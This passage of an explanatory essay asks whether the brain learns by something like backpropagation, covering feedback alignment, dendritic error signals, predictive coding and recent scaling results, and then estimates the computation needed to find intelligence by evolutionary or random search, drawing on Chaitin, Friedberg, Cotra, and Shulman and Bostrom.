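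Most of the rules in *Memory by a thousand rules* were unstable without the other rules they were combined with. This complicates copying the brain piece by piece, because a perfect description of one kind of synapse might be of little use in a realistic network until researchers had described the others or found substitutes for them. A looser imitation with a simpler way to limit activity and weights would avoid much of this problem.

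The searches also relied on neuroscience. People chose the types of neuron, the general form of the rules and the range of time constants, and they judged success partly by resemblance to a real cortex. So the results fit better with the view that a few principles from neuroscience are enough than with the view that none are needed.

A human brain has about 17 million times as many neurons as these networks. Even at this small scale, the evolutionary search began to fail when Confavreux and colleagues let several complicated rules change together, because it was hard to write a score that ruled out unrealistic solutions. One of the more complicated rules worked during the search but made the network's activity swing up and down when the simulation ran longer.

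Harder tasks may also leave far fewer rules to choose from. Suppose 10,000 sets of rules let a network tell old stimuli from new, and only one in ten of the remaining sets supports each further ability. After four more abilities, only one set would be left. The real proportion might be much higher or much lower, and we can't estimate it from novelty detection, which requires little more than a lasting trace of what the network has seen. Learning to speak or plan requires changing synapses many steps away from the result, and a rule can keep 5,120 neurons stable without determining which way those synapses should change.

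## Whether the brain does something equivalent to backpropagation

If the brain does something equivalent to backpropagation, engineers already know the main principle of how it learns, and they may be able to ignore much of the variety at real synapses. If the brain uses something better, engineers may still have to find it, and the brain would be an obvious place to look.

*Brains and backprop*, a 2018 essay on forecasting human-level AI, treats the brain's learning algorithm as evidence of whether human-level AI needs an undiscovered algorithm, which it calls a "secret sauce", or mainly better versions of existing ones. If the brain uses backpropagation, then evolution and engineers found the same solution, so there is probably no secret sauce and human-level AI may be fairly close. If evolution could have produced backpropagation but the brain uses something else, the brain's algorithm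 is probably better and human-level AI is further off. If evolution could not have produced backpropagation, just as it could not produce wheels, the essay draws no conclusion.

The second case rests on the assumption that evolution would have found the best solution open to it. But the best learning rule for an animal, which has to learn from few examples on very little energy, may not be the best for engineers, who can supply far more of both. Backpropagation could therefore be enough for human-level AI even if the brain has a better rule. The brain's advantages may also come from somewhere else, such as inherited wiring, which Zador emphasises, or reward functions, which Marblestone emphasises.

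The first case has a similar weakness. One commenter on the essay argued that children hear too few sentences to work out grammar from nothing, so inborn structure must account for much of their ability to learn it. Discovering that children use backpropagation would reveal little about that structure.

Another commenter pointed out that backpropagation is only an efficient way to calculate gradients, so the important question is whether the brain follows gradients at all. The essay's author agreed. That question is broader and easier to test, because a brain could roughly follow a gradient without using textbook backpropagation.

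### Crick's objections

Backpropagation would require information that a synapse doesn't seem to have. In the earlier network with two weights in a row, the gradient for the first weight was (y − t)w₂x. A synapse in the position of w₁ would therefore need information about the strength of w₂, a different synapse on a different cell. In a deep network, each neuron would need the strengths of all the synapses between it and the output.

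Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, doubted that the brain learns by backpropagation. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Crick (1989) complained that most of the new networks were "unrealistic in important respects". Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, explain that his main worry was that backpropagation seems to need information to travel rapidly backwards along axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals. Chemical signals do travel that way, but far too slowly.

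A second set of connections could carry the errors back instead. Each one would have to keep matching the strength of its forward counterpart as the network learned. This is called the weight transport problem. Many brain areas do have connections in both directions, but neuroscientists don't believe their strengths match so precisely.

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) regard another of the critics' objections as equally serious: the errors must travel back without disturbing the neurons' ordinary activity, and no known feedback in the brain works like that. Most versions also need separate forward and backward phases, for which Bartunov and colleagues knew of no direct evidence.

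*Brains and backprop* summarises a talk in which Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation, answered several objections to the idea that the brain uses it. One objection is that brains rarely receive correct answers, but he replied that a network can learn by reconstructing its own input or by predicting part of it from the rest. Another is that neurons send all-or-nothing spikes, but he said their average rate can represent a graded number. He also suggested that the rate of change of a neuron's activity might represent its error. He had no such answer to the weight transport problem, which led him to give up the idea for a decade.

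### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap and colleagues then found that the backward weights do not have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through random weights that never change. In the two-weight network, the rule for the first weight becomes Δw₁ = −η(y − t)bx, where the fixed random number b replaces w₂. The second weight follows its usual gradient, which depends only on the error and the activity at that connection.

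If b and w₂ have the same sign, w₁ moves in the right direction from the start. Suppose instead that b is 1 and w₂ is −0.5, with w₁ = 0.1, an input of 1, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The output gets worse at first, falling from −0.05 to about −0.21 in five steps, because w₁ grows when it should shrink. But a larger w₁ makes the middle unit more active, which pushes w₂ upwards faster. After nine steps, the forward weight w₂ has adapted to the random backward weight b by becoming positive too. Both weights are then moving in the right direction, and the output eventually reaches the target.

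The same thing happened in larger networks. At first the signal that reached the middle layer was at about 90 degrees to the one backpropagation would have sent, so it didn't help. The angle then shrank as the forward weights adapted, but never reached zero. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of test images, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. Its error rate rose only to 2.4% when Lillicrap and colleagues removed half of the forward and backward connections at random. In a simpler test, a rule that sent every neuron the same reward signal learned much more slowly than either method.

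So a brain would not need exact copies of its forward weights to assign credit, at least in small networks. But handwritten digits are an easy test, and *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* notes that feedback alignment gets worse as networks get deeper. Crick's successors can also still raise the other serious objection, because feedback alignment needs a separate path for the errors.

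### Error signals in dendrites

The apical dendrites could provide that path. They are partly isolated from the cell body and receive signals from higher areas of the cortex, so a neuron might use them to receive corrections while its cell body functions as usual. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017) describes an early model of this kind, which still needed two successive phases because it obtained its teaching signal by comparing the plateau potentials in each.

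*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) describes a model in which each dendrite computes an error locally by subtracting inhibition from nearby cells from excitation from higher layers. If the excitation is 5 and the inhibition is 3, the error is +2; if the excitation is 3 and the inhibition is 5, it is −2. The dendrite can therefore represent both positive and negative errors, even though neurons can't fire at negative rates. The model draws on experiments in which signals from the cortex seemed to supply targets for learning in the hippocampus through electrical events in the apical dendrites. Such signals may therefore help determine when a place cell should have a plateau.

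In simulations, this mechanism adjusted the right synapses across several layers. Such models show that real neurons have parts suitable for assigning credit, but they can't show that neurons use them this way.

### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

In predictive coding, each layer of neurons tries to predict the activity of the next, and extra neurons represent the errors in those predictions. For the two-weight network, the total error, or "energy", is

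E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(y − w₂h)².

If the output is free to vary, the network settles at h = w₁x and y = w₂h, exactly like an ordinary network. To teach it, one holds the output at the target t and lets the middle unit settle wherever the energy is lowest. Setting the slope with respect to h to zero gives

h − w₁x = w₂(t − w₂h).

The left side is the error at the middle unit, and the right side is the remaining error at the output multiplied by w₂. The activity of the neurons has therefore carried the error back from the output, as the backward pass does in backpropagation. Each weight can then change in proportion to the product of the activity at its input and the error at its output, for example Δw₁ = η(h − w₁x)x.

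The formula still contains w₂, so the feedback connection has to match the forward one. Song, Millidge and colleagues suggest in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024) that the two could come to match because learning changes both by the same amount and, if synapses also decay slowly, any initial difference fades.

Researchers had mostly tried to make predictive coding imitate backpropagation, which it does if the target pulls on the output only very weakly. Song and colleagues argue that using such a weak pull loses predictive coding's main advantage. With a strong pull, in what they call prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and the synapses then change to make that activity permanent.

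In their illustration, a bear expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing because its ear is injured. Backpropagation weakens the whole path from sight to sound, including the part shared with smell, so the bear also expects the smell of salmon less.

Suppose the sight of the river activates one middle unit, which predicts both sound and smell, and every weight is 1. The correct sound is 0 and the correct smell is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of backpropagation lowers the predicted sound from 1 to 0.81 but also lowers the predicted smell from 1 to 0.90. In prospective configuration, the middle unit first settles at ⅔. The predicted smell is then ⅓ too low, so the connection to smell grows stronger, which offsets most of the drop in the predicted smell. After one step, the predicted sound falls to 0.92 and the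 predicted smell only to 0.99. This step is smaller, but for the same improvement in sound, backpropagation lowers the predicted smell more than three times as much.

Song and colleagues compared prospective configuration with backpropagation in networks that gave the same outputs when their weights were the same, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Prospective configuration learned faster in a 15-layer network and when it had to change the weights after every example. It also forgot less when it alternated between two sets of clothing pictures, and did better with little data and on three standard tasks with rewards.

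They also used prospective configuration to model human learning. In one experiment, participants moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it sideways. They learned to expect a push in one direction with a blue background and in the opposite direction with a red one. Later, when they felt the "blue" push against a red background, they also adjusted their behaviour for blue. Prospective configuration reproduced this because the push reactivated the unit that stood for the blue context. Backpropagation in the same network did not reproduce it, because that unit stayed inactive and its outgoing weights could not change. In another experiment, brain scans suggested that when one of two options failed to pay out, people raised their estimate of the other. Again, only prospective configuration reproduced the result.

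This is decent evidence against plain backpropagation in small networks as a model of human learning. It is weaker evidence for prospective configuration, because other researchers had already explained both findings by assuming that people infer a hidden state of the world, which the brain could do in several ways. The comparison also favoured learning from single examples, whereas engineers usually average over many examples before changing the weights, which smooths out backpropagation's erratic steps.

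If Song and colleagues are right, the brain has a better rule than backpropagation for the conditions animals face. *Brains and backprop* predicts a long wait in that case, but the rule already runs on ordinary computers. Its inventors derived it from existing models without needing to confirm it in a living brain first. Its main practical drawback is that settling takes a lot of computation, although they cite later work that reduces the amount by changing the weights after each step of settling.

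### How well brain-like rules scale

A learning rule that works on digits may fail on harder tasks. In 2018 Bartunov and colleagues, who included Lillicrap and Hinton, tested several brain-like rules on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks trained with backpropagation misclassified 71% of test images, and those trained with feedback alignment misclassified 93%. Target propagation, in which a second set of connections learns to send back desired activities instead of errors, had an error rate of at least 98%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

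Backpropagation itself scored poorly because the researchers used a network without shared weights. Most image networks apply the same weights at every position in the picture, which a brain could do only if many synapses kept exactly the same strength. Bartunov and colleagues warned that better tuning might help the brain-like rules, and later work proved them right. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) lists the best results for each family of rules. Backward weights that matched only the signs of the forward weights brought the error on ImageNet within a few percentage points of backpropagation's. With Weight Mirror, a method in which the backward weights learn to match the forward ones, a 50-layer network had an error of 23.4%, compared with 22.9% for backpropagation.

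Predictive coding took longer to approach backpropagation's performance. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) came close with 15 hidden layers on a reduced version of ImageNet. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) trained networks of more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) trained a 10-layer network on full-size ImageNet. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses for 13.2% of images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation.

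Their best method pulled the output slightly towards the target, then slightly away from it, and compared the two settled states. As the pull gets weaker, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation. On the harder of two smaller datasets, this method beat methods that set the output directly to a value nearer the target and don't generally follow a gradient. The result shows that a network can obtain a good gradient by settling, but it doesn't confirm that the advantages Song and colleagues claim for a strong pull survive in large networks. Comparing two settled states is also harder to justify biologically, though Kerjan and colleagues found that a version with only one settled state was still competitive.

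Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, improved a variant of feedback alignment that sends the output error straight to every layer. They argue that fixed backward weights fail in deep networks because the right correction depends on what the network is doing at the time. So they gave each layer a small helper network that learns to imitate the layers above it and translates the output error into a correction for that layer. On ImageNet, this cut the error rate of a 32-layer network from 55.8% to 38.7%, but backpropagation reached 30.8%.

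| Rule | Test | Error | Error with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment (2016) | Handwritten digits | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Feedback alignment (2018) | ImageNet, no shared weights | 93.1% | 71.4% |
| Weight Mirror (2019) | ImageNet, 50 layers | 23.4% | 22.9% |
| Predictive coding (2026) | ImageNet, 10 layers, five guesses | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| Feedback alignment with helper networks (2026) | ImageNet, 32 layers | 38.7% | 30.8% |

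The last of these uses more backpropagation than its title implies. Lin and colleagues divided the network into three blocks and used ordinary backpropagation within each. When they applied their method layer by layer, on an easier set of photographs in 100 categories, it reached 50% accuracy, compared with 68% for backpropagation.

The learning rules that do best at scale are mostly those that follow the gradient most closely. Rules that send no error back through the network do much worse. In Forward-Forward learning, for instance, each layer is trained to respond differently to good and bad examples without feedback from the layers above. Al Mubasher and Awad give its best ImageNet error as about 74%, against 24% for a standard network trained with backpropagation. They found no strictly local rule that matched backpropagation on full-size ImageNet or in a large language model.

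A learning rule that works well in the brain's circuits might do badly in an artificial network, because engineers have spent decades designing these networks to suit backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that today's chips suit it too. Poor performance there would therefore be weak evidence that any good learner, including the brain, needs to approximate the gradient.

### Evidence from living animals

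Looking for error signals in the brain has been hard because neuroscientists rarely know what any one neuron contributes to behaviour. Without knowing whether a neuron should become more or less active, they can't tell a correction from any other signal. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues at MIT avoided this problem by deciding themselves what the neurons would do. The McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* describes the experiment, which was published in *Nature* in February 2026.

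The team connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex to a visual display. A mouse earned a sugary reward when one group of these neurons became more active and the other less active, and the mice learned to do this within a week. Meanwhile, the team recorded activity in the neurons' dendrites and cell bodies. The dendrites of the two groups received opposite signals, as expected if each neuron gets its own correction. When the team suppressed the signals in the dendrites, the mice failed to learn.

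A single reward signal sent to the whole brain could not have driven one group of neurons to become more active and the other less active. Harnett calls the result the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. The result makes models that rely only on a shared reward much less plausible for this kind of learning, and it fits the idea that error signals arrive at dendrites.

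This result doesn't single out backpropagation, because feedback alignment, predictive coding and prospective configuration also send different signals to different neurons. The chosen neurons controlled the display directly, like a network's output layer, where credit assignment is easiest. A harder test would be whether neurons several steps further back receive suitable corrections too. Dendrites also help neurons compute, so suppressing them might have disrupted more than the teaching signal.

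*Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, by Scheib, Newman and colleagues, describes recordings from dendrites and cell bodies while animals learned a task. The two parts carried different information about cues, movements and corrections. This is also what one would expect if dendrites handle errors, but a signal about a corrective movement doesn't necessarily change synapses.

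Comparing trained networks with brain scans is a less promising way to settle the matter. DiCarlo and others have shown that networks trained by backpropagation respond to images much as neurons do, but this does not show that the brain learned in the same way. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared human brain scans with networks trained by four learning rules and with a network that had random weights. In the first visual area of the cortex, the untrained network could match the brain better than the one trained by backpropagation, so some of the resemblance must come from the architecture.

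Other observations suggest that following a gradient is at most part of what the brain does. Vaccar's *Does the brain learn in the same way that machines learn?* reports three findings that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh couldn't readily explain as improving a single score. The way neural activity varies stays surprisingly rigid during learning, even simple tasks involve several learning processes, and some large changes in activity are unrelated to the task. The brain could still use gradients for one of those processes. Engineers would then already have that part, but they might need neuroscience, or their own experiments, to find out what the others contribute.

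## What it would cost to find intelligence by blind search

A premise of the strict argument for neuroscience is that trial and error would take too long. Whether that is true depends on how many trials a search needs and how much computing each trial takes, and both vary enormously with the kind of search.

### Counting the possibilities

If Kurzweil's lower estimates are right, about 25 million bytes could specify the brain's basic design. That is 200 million bits, so there are 2 to the power of 200 million possible specifications, a number with about 60 million digits. If a computer had tested a billion billion of them every second since the universe began, the number tested would have only 36 digits.

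Evolution can't have worked through such a list either. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Even if 10⁴⁰ creatures had each had a different design, they would have covered all the possibilities for only 133 bits. Baum used the estimate to argue that evolution did not rely on brute force.

Selection can keep partial successes, as in the earlier example with 100 design choices, so evolution doesn't have to search blindly. A favourite creationist argument overlooks this. As Cepelewicz describes it in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (2018), a medium-sized human protein is a chain of about 300 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds. That makes 20³⁰⁰, or about 10³⁹⁰, possible chains, which creationists say is far too many for random mutation to have found the right one.

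How much that helps depends on how many bits have to be right together before the score improves. Suppose the 200 million bits fall into groups of k bits, and each group has only one setting that works, which raises the score whatever the other groups contain. Searching one group at a time then takes at most about 2ᵏ trials per group.

| Bits that must be right together | Trials for all 200 million bits |
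|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | 10¹³ |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 100 | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| All of them | A number with 60 million digits |

The size of the whole specification matters much less than the size of each group, because doubling the specification only doubles the number of trials, and adding a single bit to every group has roughly the same effect. If a thousand settings of each group work equally well, finding one takes about a thousandth as many guesses.

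Trial and error is hopeless only if intelligence requires large parts that are useless until complete. That might be true of some parts of a learning system, but nobody has measured it. Shulman and Bostrom say the difficulty depends on unknown facts about the possible designs, such as how well they suit hill-climbing, a search that keeps any change that raises the score.

A search doesn't have to improve at every step, though. The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* describes a simple model in which evolution searches for rules that produce longer-lived patterns. Many mutations leave the lifetime unchanged, but they accumulate until one more small change produces a longer-lived pattern. A search can therefore cross stretches without improvement, but it has no guidance there, and if a stretch is long enough, the search becomes blind guessing again.

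### Chaitin's mutating programs

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin calculated how much faster a search can go if it keeps its partial successes. In an essay for Inference, he calls the random evolution of DNA "too complicated, too messy" to treat mathematically, so he studies the evolution of computer programs instead. His main model, in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010), has a single program that calculates a whole number, and a larger number means a fitter program. A random mutation changes the program, and the new version replaces the old one only if it calculates a larger number.

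A program can name a slightly larger number by adding 1, but the challenge is to reach the largest number that any program of N bits can name, which grows with N faster than any function a computer can calculate. Chaitin shows that a program can do roughly this well if it contains the first N binary digits of Ω, the probability that a program written by tossing coins will eventually stop. Fitness therefore rises as the program accumulates correct digits of Ω.

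The useful mutations add ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to the program's current estimate of Ω. If the estimate goes too high, the new program never stops, and selection rejects it. Suppose Ω is 0.7 and the estimate starts at 0. Adding ½ gives 0.5, which is still below Ω. Adding ¼ would give 0.75, which is too high. Adding ⅛ instead gives 0.625, then adding 1/16 gives 0.6875, and each later addition that selection keeps brings the estimate closer to Ω.

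Chaitin compares three ways of reaching N correct digits. In an exhaustive search, a single mutation must supply the whole answer, which takes about 2ᴺ trials. An intelligent designer tries the useful mutations in the right order and needs about N trials. In cumulative random search, the same mutations turn up by chance, mixed with useless ones. The wait for each useful mutation is roughly proportional to its place in the sequence, so the total grows roughly as 1 + 2 + 3 + … + N, or about N².

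| Search | Trials | N = 100 | N = 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 2ᴺ | 10³⁰ | A number with 60 million digits |
| Random, but cumulative | About N² | 10,000 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Designed | N | 100 | 200 million |

These figures leave out constants and some slowly growing factors. Chaitin's result also depends on the generous assumption of an oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a program will stop. No real computer can do this. He is comfortable using the oracle to compare two organisms, but calls it "questionable" to use it to filter out mutations that never finish.

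Chaitin's mutations are also very powerful. Any program can serve as a mutation, and one that is n bits long has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so a short program that rewrites the entire organism is fairly likely. In an earlier version, mutations could only change, delete or insert a few neighbouring bits, and he couldn't prove that random search would do any better than starting afresh each time. He suspects that progress may not accumulate at all for one harder measure of fitness, and he describes the theory as at best a sketch.

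Still, the model shows that random changes don't by themselves make a search exponentially long. But with 200 million bits, the designer needs 200 million times fewer trials than the cumulative random search. If each trial took a second on one processor, the designer would finish in about six years, and the random search would take over a billion. Knowledge of the brain could therefore save an enormous amount of time, even if a search without it would eventually succeed.

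### The cost of changing many weights at once

A search that changes a network's weights directly can usually find small improvements, but it has trouble finding the direction in which the error falls fastest. Suppose a network has n weights and its error is a smooth round bowl, with the best weights at the bottom. The gradient lies along the line to the bottom, so one step of the right length reaches the bottom. A random direction is usually almost at right angles to that line. If the angle is θ, moving to the lowest point along the random direction removes a fraction cos²θ of the error, which averages 1/n.

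With 10 weights, each trial removes a tenth of the remaining error on average, so it takes about 7 trials to halve it. Halving the error takes about 690 million trials with a billion weights, because each trial removes only a billionth of it on average. Each trial also requires running the network at least twice to find which way the error slopes, which takes about as much computation as one step of backpropagation.

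Gradient descent needs many steps on real problems too, but the ratio can be much the same. In *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, Werfel, Xie and Seung calculated it for a network with N inputs, M outputs and no middle layer, trained to imitate another network from a stream of random examples. They compared gradient descent with weight perturbation, which adds random noise to every weight, and node perturbation, which adds it only to the outputs.

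| Method | Share of the error removed by each example | With 20 inputs and 25 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1/N | 1/20 |
| Node perturbation | 1/(MN) | 1/500 |
| Weight perturbation | 1/(MN²) | 1/10,000 |

The network in the last column has 500 weights, and weight perturbation is 500 times slower than gradient descent. Werfel and colleagues attribute this to noise. On average, the random changes point in the direction of the gradient, but in a network with n weights, each change also contains noise about √n times as large as the useful part. Averaging over n trials reduces the noise by a factor of √n, so it takes about n trials to bring the noise down to the size of the useful part. Changing the weights one at a time also takes about n trials, one for each weight. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny reached a similar result in 2017 for convex problems, in which any local minimum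 of the error is also the lowest point overall. Their random methods usually need at most n times as many steps as gradient descent.

For a large network, this penalty can make a search infeasible. Suppose backpropagation can train a network with a billion weights using 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or FLOP. If training by random changes to the weights took a billion times as much computation, it would need 10²⁹ FLOP. As of December 2026, Our World in Data's largest estimate for training any AI model was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The search would use about a hundred times as much computation and produce only a small network.

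But the number of trials needed depends on how many directions affect the error, which can be far fewer than the number of weights. If only 1,000 independent directions matter in a network with a billion weights, movement in the others doesn't change the error. In the bowl example, each trial then removes a thousandth of the error, and about 700 trials halve it. Werfel and colleagues say that random methods can do better when a problem has fewer effective dimensions. Node perturbation can also come close to gradient descent in a very large network if there are few outputs.

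The researchers found one more exception, when all three methods take equally tiny steps. The error then falls at the same rate, because the sideways part of a sufficiently small random change has almost no effect. The same thing happened in a network with a middle layer. With steps ten times larger, weight perturbation failed to reach a low error, and with steps a hundred times larger, node perturbation failed too. Random search therefore does worse mainly because it cannot safely take steps as large as gradient descent can. In the 2005 journal version, the researchers warn that these comparisons depend on the problem and are "not universally applicable".

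The penalty for searching at random is also much smaller when the search looks for a learning rule instead of weights. The plasticity rules that Confavreux and colleagues searched for had only 24 adjustable numbers in total. With so few numbers, it hardly matters that the search is random. Testing each rule takes the most computation, because a network has to use the rule long enough to show whether it learns anything. A rule for learning to talk might need the equivalent of years of experience before one could tell a good version from a bad one.

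### Friedberg's learning machine

In 1958, Richard Friedberg at IBM became one of the first people to try evolving programs. His simulated machine ran programs of 64 instructions and had to learn very simple tasks, such as copying a single bit from one place to another. When a program succeeded, the learning procedure gave credit to its instructions. It favoured instructions with better records and occasionally tried new ones.

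The machine learned some of the tasks, but it took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have, according to Marvin Minsky's 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Friedberg and his colleagues later improved the procedure until it was only a little worse than chance. Minsky thought they had done this mainly by making the search more random.

He saw two problems. The first was that changing a single instruction was too small a step. Nearly all the programs that differ from a useless program by one instruction are also useless, and the search wandered among them. Guessing avoids this by trying an unrelated program each time, and it soon succeeds if the task is so easy that many programs can do it. The second problem was credit assignment. Instructions do useful work in groups, so the record of a single instruction is a poor guide to its value. A useless instruction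 in a working program gets as much credit as the useful ones.

Friedberg's result shows that selection doesn't automatically beat guessing. It is weak evidence about neural networks, however, because a small change to a weight usually changes the output only slightly, whereas a small change to a program often breaks it.

### The bill for repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. They counted only the evolution of nervous systems, which began less than a billion years ago, because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They counted neurons rather than creatures because testing a creature's intelligence means simulating its brain.

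There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons combined.

The next factor is the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP, and a model that reproduces the neuron's electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. More detailed models take up to 10,000 times as much, while models that treat whole groups of neurons together might need only 1 FLOP per neuron. Finally, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than real time to fit a billion years of evolution into one year.

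Multiplying these factors gives between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. (Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ as the low end, a thousandth of what their factors imply.) A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the whole simulation would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020 as part of a forecast of transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her framework treats computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress, as Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains in a summary. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her calculation:

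10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Her animals together perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the same as Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons would need at 1 FLOP per second each. Her figure is therefore close to the low end of their estimate, and simulating the neurons in more detail would make their estimate much larger.

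Training GPT-6 Astra took about a hundred-trillionth of Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. To reach Cotra's figure in the same time, it would need about 10¹⁹ GPUs, or roughly one for every insect on Earth.

The estimate for Astra may be wrong, but not by enough to matter. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* says that even Epoch AI's most speculative figures are meant to be within a factor of 31 of the true value 90% of the time. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. A larger run may already have taken place, but it would have to be vastly larger to matter here.

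The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. If that continued, a single training run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 22 years, or 20 years at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI gives for leading language models. But companies can't keep buying more chips at this rate for two decades. Shulman and Bostrom put the improvement in ordinary computers at tenfold every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 94 years.

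### What the estimates may get wrong

Evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, so most of this computation may have been unnecessary. Intelligence has disadvantages, such as a brain that uses more energy and a longer childhood, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways of evading them. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that a programmer would notice and abandon. A programmer could instead select for intelligence with a series of gradually harder tests.

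Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten. This uncertainty is larger than almost any other in the calculation. Saving 5 orders from Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP would still leave a search about a billion times larger than Astra's training, while saving 14 would make the two about the same size. Saving 25 would leave only 10¹⁶ FLOP, which the fastest supercomputer of 2012 could do in a second. A saving of 25 orders is hard to believe, but nobody has a good way to rule out the values between 5 and 25.

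Testing might also take much less computation than simulating every animal's life, because a short test could show whether a brain is any good. Cotra treated her figure as a soft upper bound because she assumed human methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, and she gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast. Another forecaster, Marius Hobbhahn, reduced that to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

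However, both estimates count only brains. Jennifer Lin, one of the critics whose objections Ahuja and Schmidt collect, points out that rerunning evolution would also require a complex environment and bodies through which brains could sense it and act on it. Nuño Sempere suggested two ways to estimate the computation needed for the environment. Running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, so a billion years of it would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Simulating the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Either amount is negligible compared with the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

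This is true only if all the animals share one world. Minecraft takes 50 million times as much computing as one of Cotra's nematode brains. If each of the 10²¹ animals needed its own Minecraft world, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Even with a thousand animals in each world, it would be 5 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP. The environment would take less computing than the brains only if it used under 10⁴ FLOP per second for each animal, which is enough for a simple game but not for realistic physics. Robots in the real world wouldn't need a simulated environment, but they would have to live in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think repeating the important steps that way might take millions of years.

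Other critics have tried to estimate the computation required for the whole planet. A blogger called Meandering Moose assumed that simulating an atom for a second takes 1 FLOP and arrived at 10⁶⁰ FLOP for a billion years of life. Ahuja and Schmidt think 1 FLOP per atom per second is probably much too low, but also that many of those atoms had nothing to do with intelligence. Ege Erdil started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. After reducing the total to allow for inefficiency and energy that evolution never used, he got 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

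| Estimate | Total FLOP | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, from energy | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Cotra, brains only | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁴ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simplest neurons | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Erdil, from energy | 10⁴⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Meandering Moose, every atom | 10⁶⁰ | 10³³ |

The estimates based on energy put an upper limit only on how much computing nature could have done. Simulating a process may take more energy than the process uses, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out. The search could also need more computing if evolution on Earth was lucky and would usually fail to produce intelligence on a similar planet. Erdil thinks this adds at most six orders of magnitude, and perhaps nothing if the abilities that matter all evolved within the last ten million years.

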